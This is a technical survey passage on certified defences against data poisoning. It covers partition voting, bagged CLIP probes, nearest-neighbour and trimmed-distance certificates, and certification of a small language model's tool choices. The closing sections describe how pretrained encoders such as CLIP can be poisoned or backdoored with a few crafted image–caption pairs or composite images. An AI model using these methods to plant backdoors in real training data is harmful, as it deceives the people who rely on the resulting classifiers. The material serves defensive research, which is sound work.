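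The proofs treat the frozen encoder as part of the base learner, like the hand-designed edge features that Wang and colleagues gave DPA. They hold only if the defender's choice of encoder doesn't depend on the training set. A defender who tried ten encoders on the suspect data and kept the most accurate one would let the attacker influence a choice that affects every vote. The encoder must also be clean, as Jia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume.

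### Transfer learning on CIFAR-10

Transfer learning reuses a network trained for one task on another. Jia and colleagues tried it with Inception-v3, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used the network to extract features from CIFAR-10 images, then trained B = 1,000 base classifiers, each on the features of m = 100 random images. They describe the increase in certified accuracy as significant but show it only in a graph, without giving numbers.

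Under the bagging formula, smaller subsamples raise the number of modified images that can be certified. Jia and colleagues' default for CIFAR-10 without pretrained features was subsamples of m = 500 images, for which even a unanimous vote among 1,000 classifiers can certify at most about 65 modified images. With m = 100, the limit rises to about 327, but networks trained from scratch learn too little from 100 images to benefit much from it.

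CIFAR-10 is a favourable test for this encoder. ImageNet has many classes of dogs, cats, birds, ships and road vehicles, so Inception-v3 had already learned from labelled photographs of most of the things the new classifiers had to recognise.

### Bagging with CLIP features

Liu and colleagues give full figures for a stronger encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the public internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give an image features similar to those of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. Captions often name what is in the picture, so photographs of the same kind of thing tend to have similar features.

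Liu and colleagues compared three base learners under bagging: a linear model on raw pixels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, and a linear probe on CLIP's image features. Each vote used 1,000 base classifiers, and the certificates held with 99.9% confidence. They tuned each learner to maximise ACPS on each dataset.

In the table, "one model" is a single model trained on the whole training set without any defence.

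| Dataset | Base learner | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, bagged vote | Points lost | ACPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | Linear, on pixels | 35.3% | 35.2% | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| STL10 | ResNet-18 from scratch | 75.5% | 55.9% | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| STL10 | CLIP probe | 98.5% | 97.9% | 0.6 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear, on pixels | 43.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 from scratch | 95.3% | 56.6% | 38.7 | 20.7 |
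| CIFAR-10 | CLIP probe | 95.4% | 90.7% | 4.7 | 359.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Linear, on pixels | 6.9% | 7.1% | −0.2 | 0.001 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 from scratch | 51.6% | 7.2% | 44.4 | 0.06 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CLIP probe | 75.1% | 62.9% | 12.2 | 19.5 |

The encoder's effect on the loss from splitting is clearest on CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-18 and the probe are almost equally accurate without a defence, at 95.3% and 95.4%. Under bagging, the ResNet-18 loses 38.7 points and the probe loses 4.7. The encoder hardly helps a classifier trained on all 50,000 images, but it helps a lot when each classifier is trained on only a few.

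The gain comes from the encoder's features rather than the simplicity of the classifier. The model trained on pixels is also linear, but it gets almost two thirds of the STL10 images wrong despite having 276,480 adjustable weights. Liu and colleagues count 10,240 for the probe.

The remaining loss is small on STL10 but not on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the error rate doubles from 4.6% to 9.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it rises from 24.9% to 37.1%. A defender who gave up the certificate could also fine-tune CLIP, which trains the encoder's own weights too, and reach 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The vote is 6.6 and 15.6 points less accurate than those fine-tuned models.

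Part of this loss comes from tuning for ACPS, which favours smaller subsamples than accuracy does. A defender who cares more about accuracy can choose larger subsamples and accept smaller certificates.

### How small the subsamples were

The certificates show roughly how many images each CLIP probe learned from. Liu and colleagues tried subsamples of m = 10, 30, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 345 changes when m = 100, so an average of 359 is possible only if m was 50 or less, which is at most about five images per class. On STL10, the limit at m = 50 is 68 changes, so an average of 70.3 is possible only if m was 10 or 30, which is one or three images per class.

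SS-DPA used an encoder trained on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, and its vote was 89.0% accurate with 50 labels per partition. CLIP reaches 90.7% with no more labels per classifier, although OpenAI did not train it for any particular dataset. A defender can therefore get similar data efficiency from an outside encoder, with a certificate that also covers inserted and altered images. However, the defender has to trust CLIP's 400 million training image–caption pairs, none of which count towards the certified size.

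The certified sizes differ greatly between datasets, partly because the datasets have different numbers of images per class. If a dataset has S images per class and each partition has s of them, there are S/s partitions and DPA's limit is S/(2s). Bagging's limit is somewhat higher but also depends on S/s. STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 images per class, so their limits are the same for a given s. Tiny-ImageNet's ACPS is less than a third of STL10's because telling 200 classes apart requires more images of each class or leaves a narrower margin.

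CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as STL10, but its ACPS is only about five times as large. The CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the CLIP features separate them less well, as the single probe's lower accuracy also shows. The average certificate is 1.4% of the training set on STL10, 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.02% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Backdoor triggers and validation images

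Liu and colleagues also computed certificates for test images with a backdoor trigger, a white 2 × 2 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. With CLIP features, ACPS was 69.9 on STL10, 357.5 on CIFAR-10 and 19.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, almost the same as without the patch. The certificate guarantees that poisoning can't change the vote on the patched image, but the patch itself could still mislead classifiers trained on clean data. A patch this small rarely does, though a larger one might, and the certificate would then apply to a wrong prediction.

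A more practical problem is that Liu and colleagues chose their settings for STL10 with 4,000 clean labelled validation images, nearly as many as the 5,000 training images they wanted to protect. A defender with 4,000 trusted images could train a single CLIP probe on those alone and ignore the suspect data, so poisoning that data would have no effect and no vote would be needed. The validation set is this large because the benchmark made it convenient, and a few hundred trusted images might be enough to choose the settings. But a better encoder also reduces the number of trusted images a defender needs to do without the suspect data.

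### What an average over correct predictions hides

ACPS leaves out misclassified images, which affects how the weaker learners rank. On CIFAR-10, the linear model on pixels has a slightly larger ACPS than the ResNet-18, 21.2 against 20.7, although it misclassifies nearly two thirds of the test images. If each error is counted as a certified size of zero, which is equivalent to multiplying ACPS by accuracy, the averages become 7.6 for the linear model and 11.7 for the ResNet-18.

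This second average also seems to explain a discrepancy in Liu and colleagues' paper. The introduction gives average certified sizes of 1.3, 2.8 and 68.8 for the three learners on STL10, but the results table gives 3.7, 5.0 and 70.3. Each figure in the introduction equals the table's figure multiplied by that learner's accuracy, so the introduction's figures are probably averages over all test images, although it describes them as averages over correctly classified ones.

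Either average can mislead on its own. A base learner that ignores its training data and always predicts "cat" is right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, and every vote is unanimous. With m = 10, its ACPS would be about 3,190, nine times that of the CLIP probe. Even with errors counted as zero, it would average 319, close to the CLIP probe's 326.

A graph of certified accuracy would show this classifier's weakness, because its line would start at 10%, while the CLIP probe's would start at 90.7%. Liu and colleagues report averages instead of such graphs, so their results don't show how many CIFAR-10 images withstand 100 poisoned examples, or whether half of them withstand 359. Without a median, their results can't be compared exactly with SS-DPA's median of 392 label flips.

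These subtleties don't change the main result, because the CLIP probe has much higher accuracy and ACPS than bagging. The study's nearest-neighbour votes on CLIP features are harder to compare with bagging, because they have a larger ACPS but lower accuracy.

### Training a probe or the whole encoder

Each base classifier can start from a copy of the encoder and fine-tune all the weights on its own subsample, instead of keeping the encoder frozen. The certificate still holds because every copy starts from the same fixed weights and a poisoned example affects only the copies trained on it. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches under bagging on STL10.

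| | Linear probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| ACPS | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Training time | 141 s | 1,860 s |
| Classification time | 226 s | 2,970 s |
| Storage | 21.5 MB | 338 GB |

The accuracies differ by 12 of the 4,000 test images, which could easily be chance. Fine-tuning takes 13 times as long as probes to train and to classify, and needs almost 16,000 times the storage, because the defender has to keep a thousand copies of the encoder. With probes, all the classifiers share one encoder, as in SS-DPA.

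Fixed features are enough here because CLIP already separates the ten classes, so a probe needs only a few images per class to match the classes to their labels. Fine-tuning could improve the features, but 10 or 30 images contain little information about how to do so.

Results from single models trained without a defence are consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuning beats the probe by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and by 3.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000. On STL10, with 5,000 images, fine-tuning is 1.5 points worse than the probe, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it overfits. Fine-tuning therefore seems to beat the probe only with more data than a voting defence can give any one classifier.

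However, STL10 is the easiest of the three datasets, so fine-tuning has almost no room to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues used only probes on Tiny-ImageNet, which would be a more informative test of fine-tuning because even a probe trained on the full dataset misclassifies a quarter of the images.

Because probes train quickly, the defender can also use more of them. Liu and colleagues found that ACPS rises with B while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose that, with m = 30 on STL10, 70% of the probes vote for the right class and 10% for the runner-up. The certified size is then about 42 with 1,000 probes and rises to about 54 with 10,000, because the statistical bounds are tighter. At the speed in the table, training 10,000 probes would take about 24 minutes.

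With the same features and vote shares, DPA with 167 partitions of about 30 images each would certify robustness to 50 inserted or removed images, but to only 25 altered ones, so bagging is the better choice against an attacker who alters existing images.

### When the pretrained features are not enough

The choice of how much to train is different for language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend the partition vote to models that write text, starting every partition from a pretrained model. In their largest experiment, the model must choose the right software tool for a user's request from the 150 in the dataset. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100 and fine-tune a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on each.

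The base learners use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to the network's layers. The certified size here is the number of changes to the training data that provably can't change the vote's result to any other valid tool.

| Training on each partition | Accuracy | Median certified size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| LoRA in the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 |
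| LoRA in all layers | 67% | 249 |

Training more of the network improves both accuracy and the certificate, even with only 100 examples per partition. With all layers trained, the median certificate is one short of the limit of 250, so practically all 500 models agree on at least half of the requests. The pretrained model by itself is right on only 40% of requests, so it has much more to learn from each partition than a CLIP probe does on STL10. Ghitu and Wicker don't report a linear probe, and training the last three layers is not the same thing. But the result suggests that frozen features are enough only when the encoder already separates the classes well.

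With all layers trained, the ensemble takes 150 seconds per response on a single graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for the pretrained model alone. Training only the last three layers makes the ensemble about six times faster, because all 500 models share the first 13 layers.

Ghitu and Wicker also split a dataset of human preferences between answers into 20 partitions and trained three pretrained language models on it. An ordinary DPA vote certified the first token of the response (a word or part of a word) against one change on 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. This fell to between 10% and 46% against nine changes, close to the limit of ten.

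The pretrained model's own 40% is also a useful baseline. It uses none of the 50,000 examples, so an attacker who poisons them can't change its answers. CLIP allows the same approach for images. Its text encoder can turn phrases such as "a photo of a cat" into features, and the defender picks the phrase whose features are most similar to the image's, without using any training images. Liu and colleagues' three base learners don't include this method. The fairest measure of what a certified vote gains from suspect training data would be how far its accuracy exceeds the pretrained model's.

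### Newer encoders and larger tasks

Liu and colleagues' paper links to ViT-B-32, a 2021 version of CLIP. A defender can easily replace it with a newer encoder, because only the probes need retraining. Better features would probably raise accuracy most on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL10, where the vote is already 97.9% accurate, they could still increase the certificates by widening the vote margin or by making probes trained on even smaller subsamples accurate enough.

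Two later papers on certified image classification use pretrained encoders, but neither shows what a current encoder would add to bagging or DPA on a large training set. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) tested bagging and DPA with large pretrained encoders on tasks with very few labelled images, and concluded that both give weaker guarantees than a method designed for such tasks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026) used features from encoders pretrained on the dataset's own images, and their certificates cover only label flips.

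ImageNet would be the natural next test. Wang and Feizi, who trained from scratch, used at most 16 partitions, with a limit of eight changes. If a probe on pretrained features needed only five images per class, the same training set could fill 256 partitions, and the limit would rise to 128 changes. That would still be only 0.01% of the training set, because each partition needs 5,000 images to hold five of each class.

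## How few labelled examples can each vote rest on?

In the finest splits that Levine and Feizi tested, each partition has an average of five images per class on CIFAR-10 (k = 1,000), two on MNIST (k = 3,000) and just over two on GTSRB (k = 400). At these sizes, some partitions contain no images of a given class.

### Classes missing from a partition

Suppose a class has S training images, so a partition holds s = S/k of them on average. The hash in effect sends each image to a random partition, so the chance that a given partition gets none of them is

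$$\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^S \approx e^{-s}$$

If a subset has s images per class on average, the chance that it has none of a given class is 0.7% for s = 5 and 13.5% for s = 2. A classifier can't predict a class that was missing from its training data, so at s = 2 the base classifiers can't average more than 86.5% accuracy, however good their features are.

The effect on the certificate depends on where the lost votes go. Suppose the base classifiers make no other mistakes. If the lost votes scatter thinly over many classes, the margin share is about $1-e^{-s}$. If they all go to one lookalike class, each lost vote also helps the rival, and the margin share is only $1-2e^{-s}$. The certified size is then at most

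$$\frac{k}{2}\left(1-e^{-S/k}\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{k}{2}\left(1-2e^{-S/k}\right)$$

With scattered votes, the bound keeps growing with k and approaches S/2. With a lookalike, the bound peaks at about 0.19S, when partitions hold an average of 1.7 images of the class. It reaches zero when that average falls to 0.69, because half of the partitions then have no images of the class.

Rare classes reach this point first. Take a traffic sign with 210 training images, less than a quarter of GTSRB's average of 912.

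| k | Images of the sign per partition | Partitions without it | Largest certified size, votes scattered | Largest certified size, one lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 1% | 24 | 24 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 12% | 43 | 37 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 35% | 65 | 30 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 59% | 81 | none, vote is wrong |

A lookalike is a realistic worry for traffic signs, since two speed-limit signs may differ by one digit. At k = 400, SS-DPA classifies 95.8% of GTSRB's test images correctly and has a median certified size of 176, but a sign this rare could not have a certificate above 81. Averages and medians over the whole test set can hide this limit.

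Missing classes only partly explain why base classifiers trained on small partitions are inaccurate. On MNIST at k = 3,000, they account for at most 13.5 percentage points of the 50.5% average error rate that Levine and Feizi measured. They may matter more for SS-DPA on GTSRB at k = 400, where the base classifiers are wrong 16.4% of the time and a sign class of average frequency is missing from about 10% of the partitions.

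A defender can't avoid this by dividing each class evenly among the partitions, because an inserted image would shift later images into other partitions, and an attacker who flips labels controls the labels the defender would sort by. Against label flips, the alternative is to use larger partitions whose votes provably withstand several flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried this, using linear classifiers smoothed over random labels and applying the certificate of Rosenfeld and colleagues inside each partition.

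### Classifying by the nearest class average

When a partition has only a few images per class, its base learner should have little to fit. ProtoNet, a standard method for classifying from so few examples (few-shot classification), averages an encoder's feature vectors for each class and gives a new image the label of the class with the nearest average. With one image per class, the new image gets the label of the image whose feature vector is nearest.

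ProtoNet has no weights to train once the encoder is fixed, so it is fast and deterministic, as DPA requires. In *FCert*'s timing test with CLIP features, building a ProtoNet classifier took 8.7 milliseconds and training a linear probe took 112. But ProtoNet can't solve the missing-class problem, because a class without images has no average. A single poisoned image can also move an average anywhere, so the whole vote still counts as lost in the certificate.

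FCert used ProtoNet as the base learner for both DPA and bagging, on tasks with 5 to 15 labelled images per class. It did not test ProtoNet on a large training set such as CIFAR-10, where a thousand partitions could each have five images per class. ProtoNet's class averages would probably work there too, because Liu and colleagues bagged CLIP probes on CIFAR-10 with at most about five images per class for each probe, and the vote was 90.7% accurate.

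### Making every labelled image a voter

With k = N, each partition holds one image, and its classifier can predict only that image's label. If all N classifiers voted on every test image, the result would always be the most common label in the training set. The vote becomes useful when only the classifiers trained on the images most similar to the test image vote, as in nearest-neighbour classification.

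Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that this old method comes with its own certificate. Let the q nearest training images vote, with $V_a$ votes for the winner a and $V_b$ for the runner-up b. The certified size is

$$\rho(x)=\left\lceil\frac{V_a-V_b+\mathbb{1}[a>b]}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

An attacker can insert an image next to the test image, which pushes out the farthest of the q neighbours. Removing a neighbour lets in the next nearest image, and altering an image can replace one neighbour with another. Each of these attacks replaces at most one vote, so the lead shrinks by at most two. If 3,000 of 5,000 neighbours vote "truck" and "car" comes second with 800, the prediction withstands about 1,100 poisoned images. Ties here go to the class with the higher index. An altered image counts as one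 change here and as two in DPA.

Since only S images can vote for a class, the certified size can't exceed about S/2, which is 2,500 on CIFAR-10. DPA would have the same limit if every partition held one image of each class. Voting by neighbours makes the limit easier to reach, because each voter needs only its own label, not an example of every class. Rare classes are still at a disadvantage. For the sign with 210 images, the certified size is at most about 105, and if q is 1,000, at least 790 votes go to other signs.

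Liu and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour vote with hand-designed edge features and with CLIP features. The last column shows the average certified poisoning size (ACPS) for CLIP divided by the number of training images per class.

| Dataset | Accuracy, edge features | ACPS, edge features | Accuracy, CLIP | ACPS, CLIP | Share of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 23.0% | 14.3 | 96.3% | 138.7 | 28% |
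| CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 164.2 | 86.5% | 929.4 | 19% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.8% | 13.2 | 58.3% | 51.6 | 10% |

With CLIP features, the certificates are 2 to 2.6 times as large as those for bagged CLIP probes, but accuracy is 1.6 to 4.6 points lower. The certificates remain about twice as large even if each misclassified image counts as zero, so the lower accuracy doesn't explain the advantage.

Liu and colleagues say the certificates are larger because one poisoned image can affect several of bagging's classifiers, but the share of the vote it affects is more informative. In bagging on CIFAR-10 with subsamples of 50, a poisoned image reaches one classifier in a thousand on average. An average certificate of 929 requires at least 1,859 neighbours, so Liu and colleagues must have used 3,000 or 5,000, the only values they tried that are large enough. One poisoned image therefore controls at most one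 vote in 3,000.

Accuracy is lower because nearest-neighbour voting doesn't use the labels to learn which features matter. A linear probe can give more weight to the features that separate cats from dogs, while the distance used here, the sum of absolute differences, weights all features equally. Using a large number of neighbours also lowers accuracy, since many of them may not closely resemble the test image. Liu and colleagues found that as the number of neighbours, q, grows, accuracy falls, while ACPS rises and then falls. They chose the q that gave the largest ACPS, so a defender who preferred accuracy could use fewer neighbours.

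### Certifying several test images together

Jia and colleagues study a variant in which all training images within a fixed distance of the test image vote. They tighten the certified accuracy by treating the attacker as having one budget for several test images. To take votes away from "cat" on one test image, the attacker has to remove or alter "cat" training images, which takes no votes away from "dog" on another.

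Suppose three test images have different predicted labels, each with a lead of 15 votes, and the attacker can alter ten training images. Each prediction on its own withstands only about seven changes, so none gets a certificate. But when the three are considered together, the ten altered images can at worst add ten votes to every rival, reducing each lead to five. Ignoring ties, the attacker must also remove five votes from each prediction to overturn it. Ten removals are enough to overturn only two predictions, so at least one of the three stays correct.

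On MNIST with 1,000 poisoned images, this joint certificate raised the certified accuracy of the fixed-distance vote by 15.1 points, to 22.9 points above bagging and 40.8 above DPA. The DPA comparison is lopsided, however, because DPA could only score zero with that many poisoned images. Its 2,500 partitions can certify at most 1,250 changes, or 625 altered images.

### FCert: comparing trimmed distances

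A vote records which class is nearest but not by how much. This matters little with thousands of voters, but it discards a lot of information when there are only five or ten labelled images per class. The FCert method keeps the distances and limits how far a poisoned image can change their average.

For each class, the method measures the distance in a pretrained encoder's feature space from the test image to each of the class's S labelled images. It discards the t largest and t smallest distances, averages the rest, and picks the class with the smallest average. By default, t is as large as possible, so when S is odd, only the median distance remains.

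Write the sorted distances for class c as $d_1^c \le \dots \le d_S^c$. If the attacker replaces T images of the correct class, the worst choice for the defender is to take the T nearest and make them the farthest. The trimmed average then covers distances T places higher in the list. For a rival class, the attacker makes the T farthest images the nearest, which moves the average T places lower. For T ≤ t, this gives the bounds

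$$\overline{R}_c(T)=\frac{1}{S-2t}\sum_{i=t+1+T}^{S-t+T} d_i^c, \qquad \underline{R}_c(T)=\frac{1}{S-2t}\sum_{i=t+1-T}^{S-t-T} d_i^c$$

The prediction is certified against T poisoned images in total if the winner's highest possible average is below every rival's lowest possible average, however the attacker divides the images among the classes.

For example, a photograph of a wren might be at distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 from five labelled wrens, and 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 from five labelled finches. The medians are 4 and 9. Two poisoned wrens can raise the wren median to 7, two poisoned finches can lower the finch median to 6, and one of each can change the medians to 5 and 8. "Wren" still has the smaller median in each case, so the certified size is 2.

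Now suppose five DPA partitions each hold one wren and one finch. If the wren at distance 7 is in the same partition as the finch at distance 6, that partition votes "finch". The vote is then four to one, which certifies only one change. With five images per class, both methods can certify at most two changes, but only FCert reaches that limit here.

The certificate is also tight, because an attacker who poisons one more image than it covers can change the prediction or produce a tie by replacing images with copies of others. A larger certificate would therefore require further assumptions or a different classifier.

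### Why partitioning does badly with 5 to 15 images per class

In the FCert experiments, DPA had as many partitions as there were labelled images per class, and each bagging subsample had as many images as there were classes. Each base classifier therefore had one image per class on average. With five classes and five images each, a hash or a random draw gives a base classifier no images of a given class about 33% of the time. With ten images per class, five larger partitions would average two images per class, but five votes can certify a prediction against at most two changes.

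*FCert* also considers an attacker who can poison T images in every class. This attack is far worse for DPA than one limited to T images in total. With five classes, T = 1 allows five poisoned images, which could reach all five partitions and change every vote. FCert compares two classes at a time, so each comparison includes at most two poisoned images, one from each class. The certificates against T poisoned images in total are therefore the fairer comparison with DPA.

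The tests used CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images. They covered bird species (CUB200-2011), small photographs (CIFAR-FS, made from CIFAR-100) and ImageNet photographs (tieredImageNet). In graphs for 5 classes with 5 images each, 10 with 10 and 15 with 15, FCert matched the accuracy of ordinary few-shot methods on clean data. Under attack, its certified accuracy was higher than that of bagging, DPA and nearest neighbours. Each five-class result used only 100 test images.

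In an attack on the bird photographs, accuracy fell sharply once the poisoning exceeded what the trimming allows for. The test used 15 classes with 15 images in each, and trimmed five distances at either end, which allows for five poisoned images per class. Accuracy was 98.0% without poisoning, 94.0% with four poisoned images per class, 53.6% with six, and zero with eight, which is a majority of the class.

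Checking 25 labelled images by eye isn't enough to rule out poisoning, because an attacker can alter a correctly labelled image of a cat almost invisibly so that the encoder gives it nearly the same features as a chosen photograph of a dog. A defender could instead collect such a small set from a trusted source. Reviewers of the paper doubted how often the attack would be realistic, and the researchers accept that an attacker won't always have access to so few labelled images.

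### LeFCert: adding descriptions of the classes

Poisoning the labelled images doesn't affect how CLIP compares a test image with a phrase such as "a photo of a wren". Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, add this comparison to FCert's trimmed distances. Their method, LeFCert, gives class c the score

$$R_c=\sum_{i=t+1}^{S-t}p_i^c+\lambda\,\bar q_c\,d(x,\text{text}_c)$$

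and picks the class with the lowest score. The $p_i^c$ are the sorted distances from the test image to the labelled images of the class. The last factor is the distance from the test image to the description, and $\bar q_c$ is the trimmed average distance from the labelled images to the description. The constant λ sets the overall weight of the text.

Lai and colleagues want the text to count for more when the labelled images fit the description well. Their first version of the score, which uses similarities, does this. But when they replace similarities with distances, $\bar q_c$ grows as the fit gets worse, and so does the weight on the text. This doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it contradicts their explanation of why the method works.

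The proof follows FCert's. Poisoned images can affect both trimmed terms, so the certificate shifts both lists of distances by T places in the attacker's favour. The distance from the test image to the description stays fixed.

The table gives certified accuracy with CLIP features, five classes and ten labelled images per class. T is the total number of poisoned images, and the accuracy at T = 0 is clean accuracy.

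| Dataset | Method | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | Nearest neighbours | 80% | 76% | 48% |
| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| tieredImageNet | Nearest neighbours | 82% | 76% | 56% |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% |
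| CUB200-2011 | Nearest neighbours | 86% | 78% | 46% |
| CUB200-2011 | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% |
| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% |
| CUB200-2011 | LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% |

All four methods certify nothing at T = 5, when the attacker can poison half of a class. The comparison doesn't include bagging.

FCert's advantage over DPA is less clear here than in its own paper. At T = 3, FCert is 12 points ahead of DPA on CIFAR-FS, 4 points ahead on tieredImageNet and level with it on the bird dataset. At T = 1, DPA is ahead on two of the three datasets. Each percentage comes from 50 test images, so a 4-point difference is two images.

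DPA also seems to have had more even partitions than a hash would produce. It certifies three changes on 60% to 66% of the test images, which requires at least seven correct votes for each image. With ten partitions and ten images per class, a hash would put the right class in at least seven partitions only about half of the time. An even split is valid here because the attacker can only replace images, so the defender can assign them by position. This split removes the missing-class problem, which may explain why DPA comes closer to FCert.

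LeFCert's advantage is larger, and most of it comes from the text descriptions. With λ = 0, the method reduces to FCert and loses much of its accuracy, while its results change little across the positive values of λ that Lai and colleagues tried. The natural baseline is therefore a classifier that uses only the descriptions, which poisoning can't affect. Lai and colleagues say such classifiers have limited accuracy, but their tables don't include one. If one classified 90% of the CIFAR-FS images correctly, it would be a better defence than LeFCert against five or more poisoned images.

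Lai and colleagues also certify many test images together. They find the single division of the poisoned images among the classes that puts the most predictions at risk. In a separate test on tieredImageNet with T = 4, certifying images together raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 71% to 85%. FCert reached 49% with each image certified separately.

Another variant allows for more poisoned images but assumes the attacker makes only tiny changes to them. It makes many noisy copies of each image, uses a second network to remove some of the noise, and averages the copies' features, so a tiny change to the image can move the features only slightly. On tieredImageNet, it certified 48% of the test images at T = 7, where the other certificates certify none. Ten tasks took about an hour, compared with five seconds for plain LeFCert. The guarantee doesn't cover flipped labels or replaced images.

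Text descriptions might also help DPA and bagging when a partition has no images of a class. The base learner could use the features of "a photo of a wren" in place of the missing average of image features, so that every base learner could vote for every class. Text and image features are not interchangeable, though, so a defender would have to test how often base learners correctly vote for a class represented only by text.

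## What does the certificate promise when the features come from outside the partitions?

SS-DPA and the votes among CLIP probes give every base classifier the same encoder. Levine and Feizi prove their theorem for a fixed base learner, so with a shared encoder it holds only if the encoder is the same before and after the attack. Write g(E, T, x) for the winning class on test image x when the defender uses encoder E and training set T. For any altered training set U, the certificate is

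$$g(E,U,x)=g(E,T,x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad |T\ominus U|\le\rho(x)$$

where |T ⊖ U| counts insertions and removals. The same E appears on both sides. If the attacker can also replace E with a different encoder, all k classifiers train on different features, and the proof no longer guarantees a single vote. The certified size against changes to the encoder is therefore zero, however wide the margin.

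A certificate computed with a poisoned encoder is still true, but it may apply to the answer the attacker wanted. Suppose the encoder gives one photograph of a stop sign the features of a speed-limit sign, and 990 of 1,000 probes vote "speed limit". The certified size is about 490, so 490 changes to the labelled data cannot overturn the answer, even if they are all correctly labelled stop signs added by a defender.

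The table sets out what each remedy takes on trust.

| Remedy | What must be clean | Changes the certificate covers | Changes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger augmentation | The augmentation policy and the data behind it | Inserted, removed or altered images, flipped labels | Tampering with the search for the policy |
| SS-DPA features | All the training images | Flipped labels | Any inserted, removed or altered image |
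| Outside encoder with probes | The pretraining data, the training run and the downloaded weights | Inserted, removed or altered images, flipped labels | Poisoned pretraining data, altered weights |
| Text descriptions of classes (LeFCert) | The same for both the image and the text encoder, plus the wording of the descriptions | Replaced labelled images | Poisoned image–caption pairs, altered weights |

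### Why SS-DPA cannot cover inserted images

An inserted image shifts SS-DPA's sorted order, but the defender could prevent that by using DPA's hash instead. The shared encoder is a harder problem because the inserted image also joins its training data. One image among 50,000 will usually change the features very little, but a certificate would need a proven limit on that change, and ordinary network training provides none. Semi-supervised training inside each partition, as with FixMatch, has the same weakness if every network trains on all the images.

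### Attacks on unlabelled images

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) attacks the same kind of encoder that SS-DPA uses on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR. The attack exploits the random crops that SimCLR uses to make altered copies of each image. The attacker chooses a test image and a wrong class for it, then joins the test image to photographs of that class, side by side or one above the other. When one crop falls on the test image and the other on the photograph, training pulls their features together. A classifier that later learns from these features tends to put the test image in the wrong class, even if all its own training data are clean.

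Liu, Jia and Gong added 500 of these composites to CIFAR-10 (1% of its size), pretrained an encoder on the result, and trained a one-layer classifier on the encoder's features for another task. The classifier gave the chosen image the attacker's label in 8 of 10 trials on STL10, 9 of 10 on photographs of people with and without face masks, and 5 of 10 on satellite images. Accuracy on other images mostly changed by less than a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the attack. With an encoder pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, the attack on the face-mask task still worked in 7 of 10 trials.

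These were single classifiers, but a vote among probes would probably do little better, because every probe would receive the same misleading features.

Semi-supervised learning may need even less poison. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites earlier work by Carlini in which poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that would be 50 images. The attack adds unlabelled blends of the test image with images of the wrong class. A learner that gives similar images the same label can then spread the wrong label through these blends to the test image.

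### Attacks on captioned images

CLIP's training data are easier to poison because the attacker can write the captions. Carlini and Terzis paired a chosen test image with various captions naming the wrong class. Varying the captions matters because training can match an image to a caption by moving either one's features. With many different captions, moving the one image's features is simpler than moving the features of all the captions.

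Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million captioned images gave the test image the attacker's label with 40% probability when the classifier chose among 1,000 text descriptions. Linear probes on the same encoders were vulnerable in the same cases. A backdoor that works on any image with a small patch needed 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, to reach a 50% success rate. Some backdoors that worked against classification by text descriptions failed against a linear probe.

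Carlini and Terzis also confirmed that an attacker can target the text encoder. Poisoned captions can change the features of both the images and the phrases, so the descriptions in LeFCert are not an independent safeguard. LeFCert's certificate protects against replaced labelled images only while both encoders stay fixed.

### How many poisoned items are enough

Newer evidence suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned items than on their share of the pretraining data, so a larger dataset may not be much harder to poison. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the success of an attack on CLIP-style training levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per target image. That would be fewer than one in ten million of CLIP's 400 million pairs, but the experiment used a much smaller dataset, so it doesn't show that 35 would be enough at that scale.

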